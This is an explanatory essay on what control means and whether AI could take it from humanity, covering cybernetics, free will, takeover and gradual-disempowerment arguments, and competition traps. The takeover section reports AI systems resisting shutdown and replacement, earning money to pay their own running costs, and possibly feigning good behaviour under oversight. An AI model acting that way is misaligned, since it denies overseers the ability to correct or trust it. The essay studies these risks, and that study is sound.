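# Whether AI Could Control Humanity, and Whether Humanity Is in Control Now

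## What it means to control something

Researchers, companies and governments see loss of control as one of the main dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In the best-known scenario, AI systems far more capable than people would escape human direction and decide humanity's future themselves. This worry assumes that an AI system is the kind of thing that could control humanity, and that humanity controls its own future now. Some critics dispute the second assumption, arguing that competition or the momentum of technology already steers events, so there is no human control for AI to take. Others dispute the first, arguing that any control exercised through software belongs to its owners.

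How much these people really disagree depends on what they mean by control. If every cause counts as control, then the climate and the price of oil control humanity, but if control requires perfect command, nobody has ever controlled anything. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, surveyed the literature and found that even authors who discuss loss of control at length seldom define control first. Most use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer constrain an AI system. That might lead to people losing the ability to direct their own future, which is a different loss, but it is often unclear how.

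### Causing and controlling

To control something is to bring it to a goal state and keep it there, using information about its current state. Something can cause events without controlling them. A force is a cause that pushes events in some direction but has no goal and doesn't adjust when the push goes astray.

In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used ballistic flight and remote control to distinguish causing something from controlling it. Someone who fires a rifle causes the bullet's flight but cannot correct its path if the target steps aside. A drone pilot may sit thousands of kilometres from the aircraft and act on it through a much longer and more fragile chain of causes, but still controls it, because information about the drone's position comes back in time to change the next command. If the radio link is cut, the pilot's earlier commands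 continue to have effects, but the pilot no longer controls the drone.

The shooter does have a kind of control, over the rifle before the shot and over the series of shots if there is time to see where each one lands. So whether someone has control can depend on what is being controlled and over what period.

In *Elbow Room*, his 1984 book on free will, Dennett says that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants B to be in. *What does "Meaningful Human Control" mean?*, a page on military ethics and AI, quotes this definition and breaks it into two requirements, an intention about the state of the thing and the ability to bring that state about. It adds a third from the ethicist Deane Baker, which is knowing how to bring that state about. For example, a passenger alone in a cockpit who doesn't know how to fly can reach every lever but does not control the aeroplane.

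"Whichever" in the definition means that control requires a range of options, so a driver who can only accelerate does not control the car's speed. "Normal" limits that range to what the car can ordinarily do, so the driver need not be able to make it fly. "Can" makes control an ability, which the driver keeps while letting the car roll straight ahead. "Wants" excludes anything that has no wants. A flood can sweep a car into a ditch, but it does not control the car, because it does not want the car to end up anywhere.

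Dennett concluded from this that the past and the natural world cause what people do but do not control people, the claim for which his account is best known. Dennett (2017), in *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"*, was answering the neuroscientist Sam Harris, who had likened the causes behind a person's choices to a puppeteer pulling strings. When someone sees a ripe apple and picks it, the sunlight reflected off the apple is among the causes of the action, but there is no puppeteer. The person is using information from the surroundings to get an apple. Dennett borrowed a contrast from the founders of game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Robinson Crusoe, alone on an island, has to reckon with probabilities, but once a second person lands he also has to reckon with someone who may be reckoning with him. Unlike a storm, a rival might study a sailor's habits and then use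 them.

### Feedback and its limits

A household thermostat is a simple example of control. Someone sets it to 20 °C on a winter evening, and its sensor reads 18. The thermostat compares the two numbers and switches on the boiler, which warms the room and raises the next reading. A little above 20, it switches the boiler off, the room cools, and the cycle repeats. Chin and colleagues call the three steps sensing, decision-making and intervention. The steps form a loop because each new reading includes the effect of the last intervention, along with anything else that has changed the room's temperature. Information about the effects of an action is called feedback when it helps determine the next action.

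A heater on a timer also warms the room but, like the rifle, it has no feedback. The timer turns the heater on and off regardless of the temperature, so the room overheats on a mild day and stays cold if a window is open.

A feedback loop does not guarantee control. A thermostat that takes one reading a year is useless, and even accurate, frequent readings will not keep a house warm in a blizzard if the boiler is too small. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), stated this limit precisely in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby used "variety" to mean the number of different possibilities. According to his law of requisite variety, a regulator can hold outcomes steady only if it has enough different responses to counter the disturbances it faces.

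Suppose an unheated room would settle at 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 or 20 °C, depending on the weather. These are the six disturbances. A heater that can either stay off or raise the temperature by 6 degrees offers two responses. The best policy is to turn it on in the three coldest cases and leave it off in the other three.

| Without heating (°C) | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
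| Two settings (0, +6) | 16 | 18 | 20 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Three settings (0, +4, +8) | 18 | 20 | 18 | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Six settings (0 to +10, in steps of 2) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With two heater settings, the room still ends up at three different temperatures, and no policy for choosing between the settings can do better. There are six kinds of weather, so at least one setting must be used for three of them, and adding the same amount of heat to three different starting temperatures gives three different results. In general, the number of outcomes cannot be lower than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. To hold the room at a single temperature in all six kinds of weather, the heater needs six settings.

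Ashby also stated the law in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, which for n equally likely possibilities is log₂ n. Let D be the disturbance, R the response and E the outcome, and let H(D|R) stand for the uncertainty about the disturbance that remains once one knows the response. The uncertainty about disturbance and response together is the same in whichever order one adds it up:

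H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R)

Now assume that, for any fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The outcome then reveals the disturbance, so H(D|R) is no greater than H(E|R), which in turn is no greater than H(E). Substituting and rearranging gives

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R) + H(R|D)

The last term measures randomness in the response. It is zero if the regulator always meets the same disturbance with the same response, and the formula then simplifies to H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R). Six equally likely kinds of weather have an entropy of 2.58 bits, and the heater's two settings have at most 1 bit. The entropy of the temperature is therefore at least 1.58 bits, or log₂ 3, which matches the three temperatures found earlier.

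If someone flips the heater's switch at random, H(R|D) equals H(R), and the heater doesn't reduce the uncertainty, however many settings it has. Responses help only to the extent that they carry information about the disturbance, so sensing matters as much as strength. The assumption about fixed responses fails when some disturbances make no difference to the outcome. Thick insulation, for example, evens out the weather's effects before the heater does anything, so the regulator needs fewer responses. A shepherd with one dog has far fewer moves available than the flock has possible arrangements, but can still get the sheep through the gate because most of those arrangements are equally good. Ashby's law therefore doesn't rule out controlling something more complicated than oneself, because only the variety that affects the goal counts.

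The law also gives only a lower limit on how many outcomes remain, whether or not those outcomes are good. A real thermostat doesn't reach that limit, because it detects a cold spell only after the room has begun to cool. Chin and colleagues extend the law to democracies, treating elections and procedures for removing leaders as responses to bad government. Nobody can count the disturbances a democracy faces, and Chin and colleagues accept that some may not be known in advance. The law still suggests a good question to ask about an institution, but it no longer yields a number.

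### Being in control

A thermostat controls the temperature of a room, but it would be odd to call it "in control", because it doesn't choose the target temperature. A farmer, by contrast, can control the fields and still not get what the farming was for. Chin and colleagues point out that a farmer who cannot cook will go hungry even after a good harvest.

They therefore define being in control without mentioning a thing that is controlled. Being in control means being able to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably, or "set and get goals" for short. This excludes someone whose goal is faster-than-light travel, which nobody can attain, and someone whose goal is for the sun to rise tomorrow, which will happen whatever anyone does. It also excludes a lottery player, who may win but cannot win reliably.

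According to Chin and colleagues, control requires four conditions. First, the controller must be able to set goals and replace them when they fail, as a job applicant does when they give up on one trade and try another. Second, there must be a working control loop. Third, there must be requisite variety, which depends on a distinction between what a system could do and what it will do. A powerful boiler configured never to run at full power could handle a blizzard, but it won't use that capacity. Fourth, if the work relies on parts that have their own goals, those goals must be sufficiently aligned with the larger one. A delivery company, for example, needs drivers who intend to arrive on time, but it has no reason to care about unrelated goals such as learning the guitar.

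Meeting one of the last two conditions makes the other harder to meet. A driver with wide discretion can find a way round a closed road, but can also find more ways to act against the company's interests. Tight rules prevent both. Chin and colleagues connect this to the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which an organisation has to give up control of details to keep control of results. Managers of researchers face this problem because they can't dictate the steps to a solution that hasn't been found yet.

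Control therefore comes in degrees. No goal is certain to be reached and no loop is free of faults, so nobody has complete control, but that doesn't show that people have none. Control also depends on who has it and at what level. The driver decides when to change lanes while the company decides which towns to serve, and both can be in control of their own goals at the same time. A change that makes one group better able to get what it wants may make another group less able. The question "Are people in control?" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which people and which goals. For humanity as a whole, we must also ask whether there is anyone to set a goal.

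Controlling things is different from being in control, and either can occur without the other. A sailor controls neither wind nor tide but reaches harbour by using them. In the same way, people could in principle remain in control of what they care about without directing every AI system around them. They could also lose control without anything else gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts so swamped with AI-generated fake evidence that judges can no longer do their work, even though no machine has taken over their role.

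Ratnam's essay *Autonomy, Freedom and Control* builds on Dennett's lecture by distinguishing between having options and directing oneself. Chains take away a prisoner's options. A gun to the head leaves every option physically open but forces the person to choose according to someone else's goal. Odysseus had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and survive. He gave up nearly all his options for an hour but stayed in control of the voyage.

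In Chin and colleagues' more formal definition, someone is in control if they set only plausible goals and have reliable means of achieving each one. Taken literally, people can satisfy this definition by wanting very little, so a prisoner who has stopped hoping for anything beyond the next meal would count as in control. Chin and colleagues solve much of this problem by counting the loss of the ability to set goals in some part of life as a partial loss of control. Dennett's "whichever" addresses it more directly, because it makes control depend on how wide a range of states a person could bring about if they wanted to. To compare how much control people have at two different times, we need to measure both how reliably they reach their goals and how much they could sensibly aim for.

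### The objection from determinism

Determinism is the thesis that everything that happens, including human decisions, follows from earlier events and the laws of nature. If it is true, causes that existed before a person was born settled what that person would decide this morning, and talk of control can look like a misunderstanding. In a letter of 1674, Spinoza imagined a thrown stone that becomes conscious in flight and knows that it is trying to keep moving. The stone would believe itself free because it is aware of its effort but not of the throw. Spinoza thought the human belief in freedom was of the same kind. The contemporary philosopher Gregg Caruso argues that what people do and the way they are ultimately result from factors beyond their control, so nobody deserves blame or praise in the deepest sense.

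The stone cannot use feedback to change its path, however much it wants to land elsewhere, so it is wrong about its powers as well as ignorant of the causes acting on it. Someone walking across a room steps around a chair, and would have taken another route if the chair had been somewhere else. This difference remains even if determinism is true, since a deterministic world can contain thermostats, which respond to feedback, as well as stones.

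Caruso's argument is harder to rebut, and Dennett conceded much of it. Everyone's character can be traced back to conditions they were lucky or unlucky to be born with. Nobody is the original cause of themselves, so nobody has "ultimate" responsibility. Dennett denied that control requires either. A choice made today changes the circumstances of later choices, as when someone clears the house of sweets because they know they would eat them at night. This kind of self-control is a skill that infants lack and most adults learn, with a great deal of help.

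Harris and Dennett also disagree about what "could have done otherwise" means. Harris took it to mean that a person could have acted differently with the whole universe, including their brain, in exactly the same state. Dennett replied that nobody tests an ability that way. A car going 60 miles an hour can also go 80, though not with the accelerator in its current position, and people find out what a golfer can do by watching many slightly different putts. He compared a thoughtless bridge player, who plays the ace when the six would have been better, with a mechanical doll built always to play its highest card. If the moment were replayed exactly, both would play the ace every time. But the player would have played the six if they had noticed the reason to hold back the ace, while no such reason could have changed what the doll played.

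*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) develops a similar idea in terms of what makes the difference to an action. A person's intention to raise an arm makes the difference because the arm would have stayed down without it, and would still have gone up with it in other similar circumstances. The exact state of the person's neurons fails this test, because a slightly different pattern of firing would also have raised the arm. The intention is therefore the control variable for the action, much as a thermostat's setting is for the temperature of a room, and it can be so even if it has causes of its own.

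These replies have not ended the dispute. Dennett cites a 2009 survey in which just over 59 per cent of philosophers thought free will compatible with determinism, 13 per cent thought that people have free will and that determinism is therefore false, and 12 per cent thought that determinism is true and nobody has free will. Brincker (2015), in *Evolution Beyond Determinism*, reports that many participants in the debate regard Dennett's position as incoherent, or as a denial of free will in more appealing terms. Dennett allowed that only one future may be possible from a God's-eye view, but held that people still have real options from where they stand. His critics consider an option an illusion if it exists only because of what a person does not know. Brincker criticizes most of the debate for assuming that classic determinism and indeterminism are the only alternatives, and Dennett in particular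 for thought experiments that seem to rely on reality having a fixed bottom layer.

Most of these questions don't need to be settled to discuss control in the sense of steering. Caruso's conclusion is about what people deserve, and someone who accepts all of it can still distinguish a pilot who has a working radio link from one who doesn't. If determinism is true, it applies to AI systems as much as to people, so it gives no reason to think that either has more control.

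The part of the objection about where goals come from does bear on being in control, because setting goals is half of the definition. Chin and colleagues grant that people may never have consciously chosen the beliefs and values that their larger goals draw on. Dennett answered that any sane person starts with some desires, such as those for food and love, and that people work on other desires with the same tools they use on their friends, such as reminders, reasons and the occasional scolding. Whether that is enough to make a goal one's own is still in dispute, most sharply over manipulation cases, in which another agent has planted the goal on purpose.

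## The view that people are in control now and AI could end it

The argument that people now have some control over their future starts with small things. In a rich country, someone who wants a cup of coffee can get one nearly every day of the year without controlling the farmers, shippers and baristas who supply it. People also reach some goals as a country. In the 1840s British railway companies fought over how far apart to lay their rails, and Parliament settled the dispute by law in 1846. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives this as an example of a single political decision setting the course of an industry.

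In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) try to explain why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking, boycotting companies, choosing employers whose work they approve of and giving money to causes. Kulveit and colleagues suspect it matters more that institutions cannot run without people. When they wrote, in early 2025, pay for labour made up about 60 per cent of US GDP, as it had for over a century, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Businesses therefore had to attract both workers and customers. States need people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders.

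Influence counts as control only when it is deliberate. If a king pays for schools because his army needs recruits who can read, the recruits influence his decision without controlling him. But being needed gives people bargaining power. A strike works because the employer wants the workers back. Much of the control people have rests on others depending on them. Nobody designed that dependence, and AI might remove it.

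This control is clearly partial. Markets still sustain human trafficking, tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape laws and attitudes, and ideologies have driven people to genocide. Kulveit and colleagues mention these examples. They claim only that institutions have been "fairly aligned" with what people want, and that institutions that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed because they depended on the people they were failing. This feedback is slow and brutal, but it has limited how bad things could get and for how long.

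On this view, AI systems could seize control from people, or people could lose it gradually as AI does more of the work that people have been needed for.

### How AI systems could seize control

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) explains why people might expect an AI takeover before asking what one would do to humanity. Bales argues that AI systems already outperform people in some domains, and that two feedback loops could speed up their progress: AI tools help researchers build better AI tools, and profits from AI pay for research that brings in more profit. Diminishing returns might slow both loops. If they don't, AI systems may come to outperform people at most of the things that matter for gaining power. They may also outnumber people, with many already at work in companies and armed forces.

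Suppose a bank runs an AI system whose goal is to make money by trading shares, with no limit on how much or for how long. Developers have good reason to build systems like this, since it is useful to name a goal and leave the method open. Training may also produce goals that nobody intended. Whatever a system's goal is, it will be easier to achieve with money, computing power and influence over decisions, and if the system isn't switched off. Writers on AI risk call this the instrumental convergence thesis. The trading system has the same reason to resist correction as to raise more capital, because it can't trade once it has been switched off. This is true even if it doesn't want power for its own sake or dislike anyone.

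This would be harmless if the system also cared about people, but nobody yet knows how to make sure it does. Developers train a system with examples and rewards, and it can do well on both while learning a different goal from the one they intended.

The last step in the argument is that oversight fails. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, compares humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. An applicant who means to rob the child can interview as well as one who means to help. Similarly, if an AI system understands that its overseers judge it by its behaviour, its good behaviour is no longer much evidence of good goals. Katja Grace and colleagues quote Cotra's comparison in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*.

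Parts of this argument have some experimental support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites tests in which AI systems undermined human control to the extent they could, for example to avoid being replaced. It also describes projects in which AI agents earned cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs. But it concludes that current capabilities are not enough for a loss of control. Researchers have mostly tested abilities such as self-replication and resistance to shutdown one at a time, and a takeover would require combining many of them against people trying to stop it.

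This argument could fail at several points. Training might give AI systems firm rules about means, just as most people who want money will not rob for it. Language models may make it easier to state a goal with all its ordinary human qualifications. Companies might decline to deploy systems that show no regard for people. Bales guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk. I think most readers will find the step from "power is useful" to "the system will take all the power it can get" the weakest, because it depends on how open-ended the goal is. For example, a system that only has to say, within the next minute, whether to buy one share would have little use for vast power.

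### What official definitions cover

Official definitions of loss of control, like most of the research literature, concern control of an AI system. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, describes loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A 2025 report for the research organisation RAND by Somani and colleagues describes situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with possibly catastrophic results. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes and adopts the wording of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which describes AI systems that "operate outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

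These definitions differ over whether people can recover. The European one doesn't include a condition about recovery, so it could cover a model that engineers fail to shut down for an afternoon. The 2025 International AI Safety Report required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). The 2026 wording also covers cases where a path exists but would require great sacrifice. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much broader and includes any AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which, read literally, covers many ordinary faults.

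Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to distinguish degrees of loss of control by plotting twelve scenarios from the literature. One axis showed how many people an event would harm and how badly, and the other showed how hard it would be to stop. They identified three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They left out human disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain, so their scale does not cover a future in which everyone is safe and well fed but AI systems make every important decision.

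One practical reason for this focus is that a company can test whether it is able to shut down a model, but has no test for whether humanity still directs its own future. But either kind of control can fail without the other. The European code lists "harmful manipulation", which includes distorting people's beliefs in ways that undermine democracy, as a separate risk from loss of control. A model could manipulate people in this way while obeying its owner perfectly. A model might also escape its developer and copy itself onto a few servers, creating a month of difficult work for some engineers without affecting anyone else's plans.

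*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is an exception. Its definition includes people passively ceding control, and it adds that people could lose control gradually as AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence.

### What a takeover would do to people

Bales mainly asks whether people would lose power if AI systems gained it, and distinguishes three ways they might. Domination means AI systems have illegitimate power over people. A good basketball coach's power over the players is legitimate, and so isn't domination, because the players consent to it and the coach uses it for their benefit. The philosopher Philip Pettit counts illegitimate power as domination even if nobody uses it, but Bales concentrates on cases where AI systems do use it. Incapacitation means people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, with food, shelter,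 friends and something worth doing. Disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

A takeover could bring one of these without the others. If people kept the Earth while AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy, people might live very well but have no say in most of what civilisation became. Bales would call that disenfranchisement. Rule by a single human dictator would not count as disenfranchisement, because humanity would keep its influence through the dictator, even though almost everyone else would lose their say in the future.

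Bales points out that AI systems can gain power without people losing it, because power to do things is different from power over others. Power over others, at least when it is illegitimate, always leaves someone worse off, but power to do things often doesn't. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer gets rich, and the patients get well. The instrumental convergence thesis is about power to do things, so anyone who uses it to argue that AI could take over still needs to explain why people would be worse off.

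One explanation is that AI systems would take control to use people's labour or to stop them from interfering. This requires what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, where the systems are strong enough to overpower people but not so strong that human labour is worthless to them and human resistance is no threat. Such a zone may not exist, or AI systems may pass through it quickly. Even inside it, force might be a poor strategy. Countries often get more from trade than from war, and an AI system that attacked people would give them a reason to shut it down, perhaps with the help of other AI systems.

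The other explanation is that a system with a limitless goal might take the land, energy and materials that people need, whether or not it had any interest in what they did. This explanation doesn't require a Goldilocks zone. The system could ruin people without controlling them, just as the builders of a reservoir can flood a valley without giving orders to the villagers who live there.

In April 2024, Bales listed ten claims that bear on whether people would be radically disempowered, and judged the existing arguments for them speculative and the question unsettled. Some of the claims have since become easier to believe, such as the claim that people will willingly hand power to goal-driven systems. According to the Singapore Consensus, users can now easily get AI agents that operate their whole computer, often with access to their email. Other claims are about as uncertain as they were,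 including that some systems will have limitless goals and that force will serve them better than trade.

### How control could erode

A takeover requires AI systems that pursue power, but AI Impacts gives an argument that people could lose control without them. If AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, people will hand them most decisions wherever competence matters, and whoever makes most of the decisions shapes the future. Grace and colleagues also list the obvious objection that people already own software that is far better than they are at its job, and it has not disempowered them. A driver who lets a navigation app choose the route, for example, still decides where to go.

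Kulveit and colleagues answer that the driver's position is safe as long as the economy and the state need drivers, or at least something drivers can do. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the surrounding work to people. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone has to know what to calculate. AI could do both, and then displaced workers would have no better job to move to.

Firms would have strong reasons to let this happen. Copying an AI system is quick, whereas training a person takes years, and AI systems work without rest. Employers who hire people also face minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, which have few equivalents for AI. A firm that insisted on human judgement would lose business to firms that didn't. If people expect automation, that could speed it up, since they have less reason to spend ten years learning a profession that may not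 last that long.

As wages fell, people would spend less, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want. In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer, perhaps through investments or a state income, but their share of economic influence shrinks. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. Early signs could be misleading, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while as automation spreads and then collapse before it is complete.

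The state could change in a similar way. A government funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens' work less, so it has less reason to keep them educated and content. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue. They tax their citizens little, buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and tend to be less accountable to everyone else. Soldiers and police can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might not, and AI surveillance might stop the crowd from gathering. Elections could continue, but politicians would turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant, and ignoring voters would do them less harm.

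The comparison with oil states shows that this can happen, but not that it must. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one despite its large oil revenues. Institutions that people built while they were needed may survive after people are no longer needed, at least for a time.

Culture is the least obvious of the three cases. Kulveit and colleagues argue that some ideas and customs spread because they are useful, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. A belief that ruined the people who held it usually died out when their community failed, which limited the harm it could do. That limit would weaken if AI systems could produce and pass on ideas by themselves. A minor example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended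 up in the training data of later models. Some models from other companies now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI systems reproduce it so easily.

If one of these institutions stopped serving people, the others might not protect them. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can still buy what they need, but the political problem gets worse, because they now depend for their living on a government that no longer depends on them for revenue. If people ask the government to shield them from AI-made propaganda, it gains power over what they read. If they take more direct power over the government, propaganda becomes more dangerous. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, which makes further restrictions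 harder to pass.

People could lose control without any AI seizing it, even if each system did exactly what its user asked. People would still vote, strike and complain, but with less and less effect. A reliable off switch for every model would not be enough to prevent this, because at each point somebody would have a good reason to leave the model on.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks such stories leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. Feedback can amplify a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and produces a howl, or counteract it, as a thermostat does. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only the amplifying kind, so in their scenario people watch their society move towards catastrophe without intervening.

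Many people have actively resisted new technology. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Other opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike or tried to poison training data. Jedlička adds that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled and may be better able to organise than the Luddites were.

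People also act on beliefs that may be false. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, layoffs that the public blames on AI could set off a revolt against it even if bad management caused them. The expectation of very powerful AI could then cause an upheaval that redirects or stops its development before it arrives. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity". Predictions that AI will disempower people might therefore frighten them into preventing it.

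Countries would also take different paths. The European Union has a tradition of regulating markets and protecting workers, China's Communist Party tightly controls companies and public debate, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. Jedlička therefore expects several different futures, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a disempowerment that is "global and permanent".

The complaint about feedback is somewhat unfair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they propose remedies such as mandatory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue. They say it is currently possible to intervene, but they expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because every limit means giving up something valuable, and the more people give up, the stronger their incentive to get around it.

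In reply to the historical examples, they also point out that the Luddites lost, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers, and a riot frightens a government whose soldiers might join it. If AI can do the work of both strikers and soldiers, strikes and riots lose their force. Differences between countries may not help either, because countries that restrict AI will face pressure to drop the restrictions if they become poorer and weaker than those that don't. The most powerful economies may then be the ones whose people have the least influence.

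Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while employers still need workers and governments still need taxpayers. The idea of a social singularity is Jedlička's best point here, because fear of what is coming could move people to act while they still have this leverage. But Jedlička also accepts that gradual disempowerment might continue for a long time before unrest breaks out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. Kulveit and colleagues expect a late revolt to fail. Even a successful one might not leave people in control, because upheavals often lead to outcomes that none of the participants intended.

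Strikes in occupations where AI can already do the work would be better evidence than more protests against AI, since both sides can accept that people will object. If those strikers win lasting concessions, people have sources of power that don't depend on being needed. If strikers win only where AI can't yet do the work, that supports Kulveit and colleagues. Restrictions on AI that countries kept for many years at a real economic cost would support Jedlička's view, while a pattern of countries dropping them to keep up with rivals would count against it.

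Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring, among other things, the shares of GDP that go to labour and to AI, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much democratic procedures still influence outcomes. Their theory predicts that when labour's share falls, governments will pay less attention to what their citizens want, so a fall in labour's share alone would not confirm it. If labour's share fell a long way and governments stayed as responsive as before, this link, which is central to the theory, would be in doubt.

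## The view that no one is in control

Both sides in the dispute over gradual disempowerment accept that people now have some control over where their societies are going. An older view is that they have none. On this view, the course of a civilisation results from what people do, but it doesn't follow anyone's plan, including the plans of those who seem to be in charge.

Tolstoy argued for this view in *War and Peace* (1869) by describing the battle of Borodino, which Napoleon's army fought against the Russians near Moscow in 1812. Napoleon stands on a knoll more than a mile from the village and sees mostly smoke. Riders bring him news, but many have only heard it from someone else, and the other reports are out of date by the time they reach him. One rider reports that the French have taken a bridge and asks whether the troops should cross. Napoleon orders them to form up on the far side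 and wait, but the Russians have already retaken the bridge and burned it. Another rider says Marshal Davout is dead, but he is only bruised. By the time Napoleon's orders arrive, the soldiers have either already done what he asks or cannot do it.

Napoleon's control loop fails at the first step, sensing, so his decisions and interventions fail too. Tolstoy concludes that Napoleon merely played the part of a commander. He mocks historians who thought the French would have won if Napoleon hadn't had a cold, since their reasoning implies that the valet who forgot to bring Napoleon's waterproof boots saved Russia.

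The scene is fiction written to support a thesis, but commanders of that period did have this problem, largely because of poor communications. A general with a radio and a drone would have seen the bridge burn. Even in the scene, officers have some control over the army. Whenever the soldiers get out of range of the guns, their officers re-form the ranks and lead them back under fire.

Tolstoy's larger argument is about the war itself. Napoleon could not have invaded Russia if enough of his corporals had refused to serve a second term, so Tolstoy considers a corporal's willingness to serve as much a cause of the war as Napoleon's pride. He infers that the powerful are the least free of all people, because their actions depend on so many others. But a single corporal's refusal would have left the army one man short, whereas Tolstoy himself grants that there would have been no war if Napoleon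 hadn't ordered the advance. Napoleon needed his soldiers' obedience to invade, but he still made the decision. Tolstoy is more persuasive about how the war ended, since Napoleon could choose whether to start it but couldn't make it end the way he wanted.

### Order without a designer

Tolstoy saw mostly confusion where nobody was in charge. A century earlier, the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson had noticed that the result can also be orderly. In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), he wrote that people try to remove some inconvenience or gain some nearby advantage, and end up somewhere they didn't foresee. He called the institutions that nations acquire this way "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design".

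In *Kinds of Order in Society* (1964), the economist Friedrich Hayek distinguished two kinds of order. In an organisation, somebody arranges the parts according to a plan. A spontaneous order forms when each part responds to its own surroundings and all of them follow some common rules. Iron filings scattered on paper above a magnet form a pattern whose general shape is predictable, although nobody places the filings or can say where a particular one will end up. Hayek thought languages and markets were spontaneous orders. When a bad harvest makes flour more expensive, a baker can respond by raising prices without knowing about the harvest.

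Hayek thought people could still influence such orders. A chemist can't build a crystal one molecule at a time but can create the conditions in which it grows. Similarly, legislators can influence the general character of an economy through its laws, but not its details. Ashby's law suggests that this is because no planner has as many responses available as an economy has changing circumstances, so the people on the spot have to do most of the responding. Whether a government is in control of a market therefore depends on what it wants. A government that wants cheap bread in the shops may only need to enforce contracts and let bakers compete, but one that wants a particular loaf in a particular shop will have to run the bakery itself.

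Hayek was glad that nobody controlled the details, because a fully planned society could use only the knowledge its planners had. But he also saw that a good spontaneous order depends on some rules that each person would gain by breaking, so an organisation such as a state must enforce them. Where nobody can enforce them, people may get an order that none of them wants.

### The competition trap

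Suppose two fish farms share a small lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm that dumps its waste untreated reduces both farms' profits by $200 a month. A filter prevents this but costs $300 a month to run. The table shows the monthly profits, with farm A's first.

| | B filters | B dumps |
|---|---|---|
| A filters | $700, $700 | $500, $800 |
| A dumps | $800, $500 | $600, $600 |

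If B filters, A earns $800 by dumping and $700 by filtering. If B dumps, A earns $600 by dumping and $500 by filtering. Dumping is better for A whatever B does, and the same goes for B. So both dump and earn $600 each, though each would earn $700 if both filtered. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The farmers may understand the table perfectly and still end up in the bottom right corner, because each controls only their own filter, and the condition of the lake depends on both farmers.

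The example is a smaller version of one in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. The essay is the best-known statement of the view that competition pushes civilisation towards outcomes nobody wants. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a critical reply, gives the original numbers. A thousand farms share a lake, and the waste from each costs every farm $1 a month. If they all run a $300 filter, each earns $700. If one farm then stops filtering, it earns $999 while the rest earn $699, so the others stop too. Once no farm filters, none of them makes any money.

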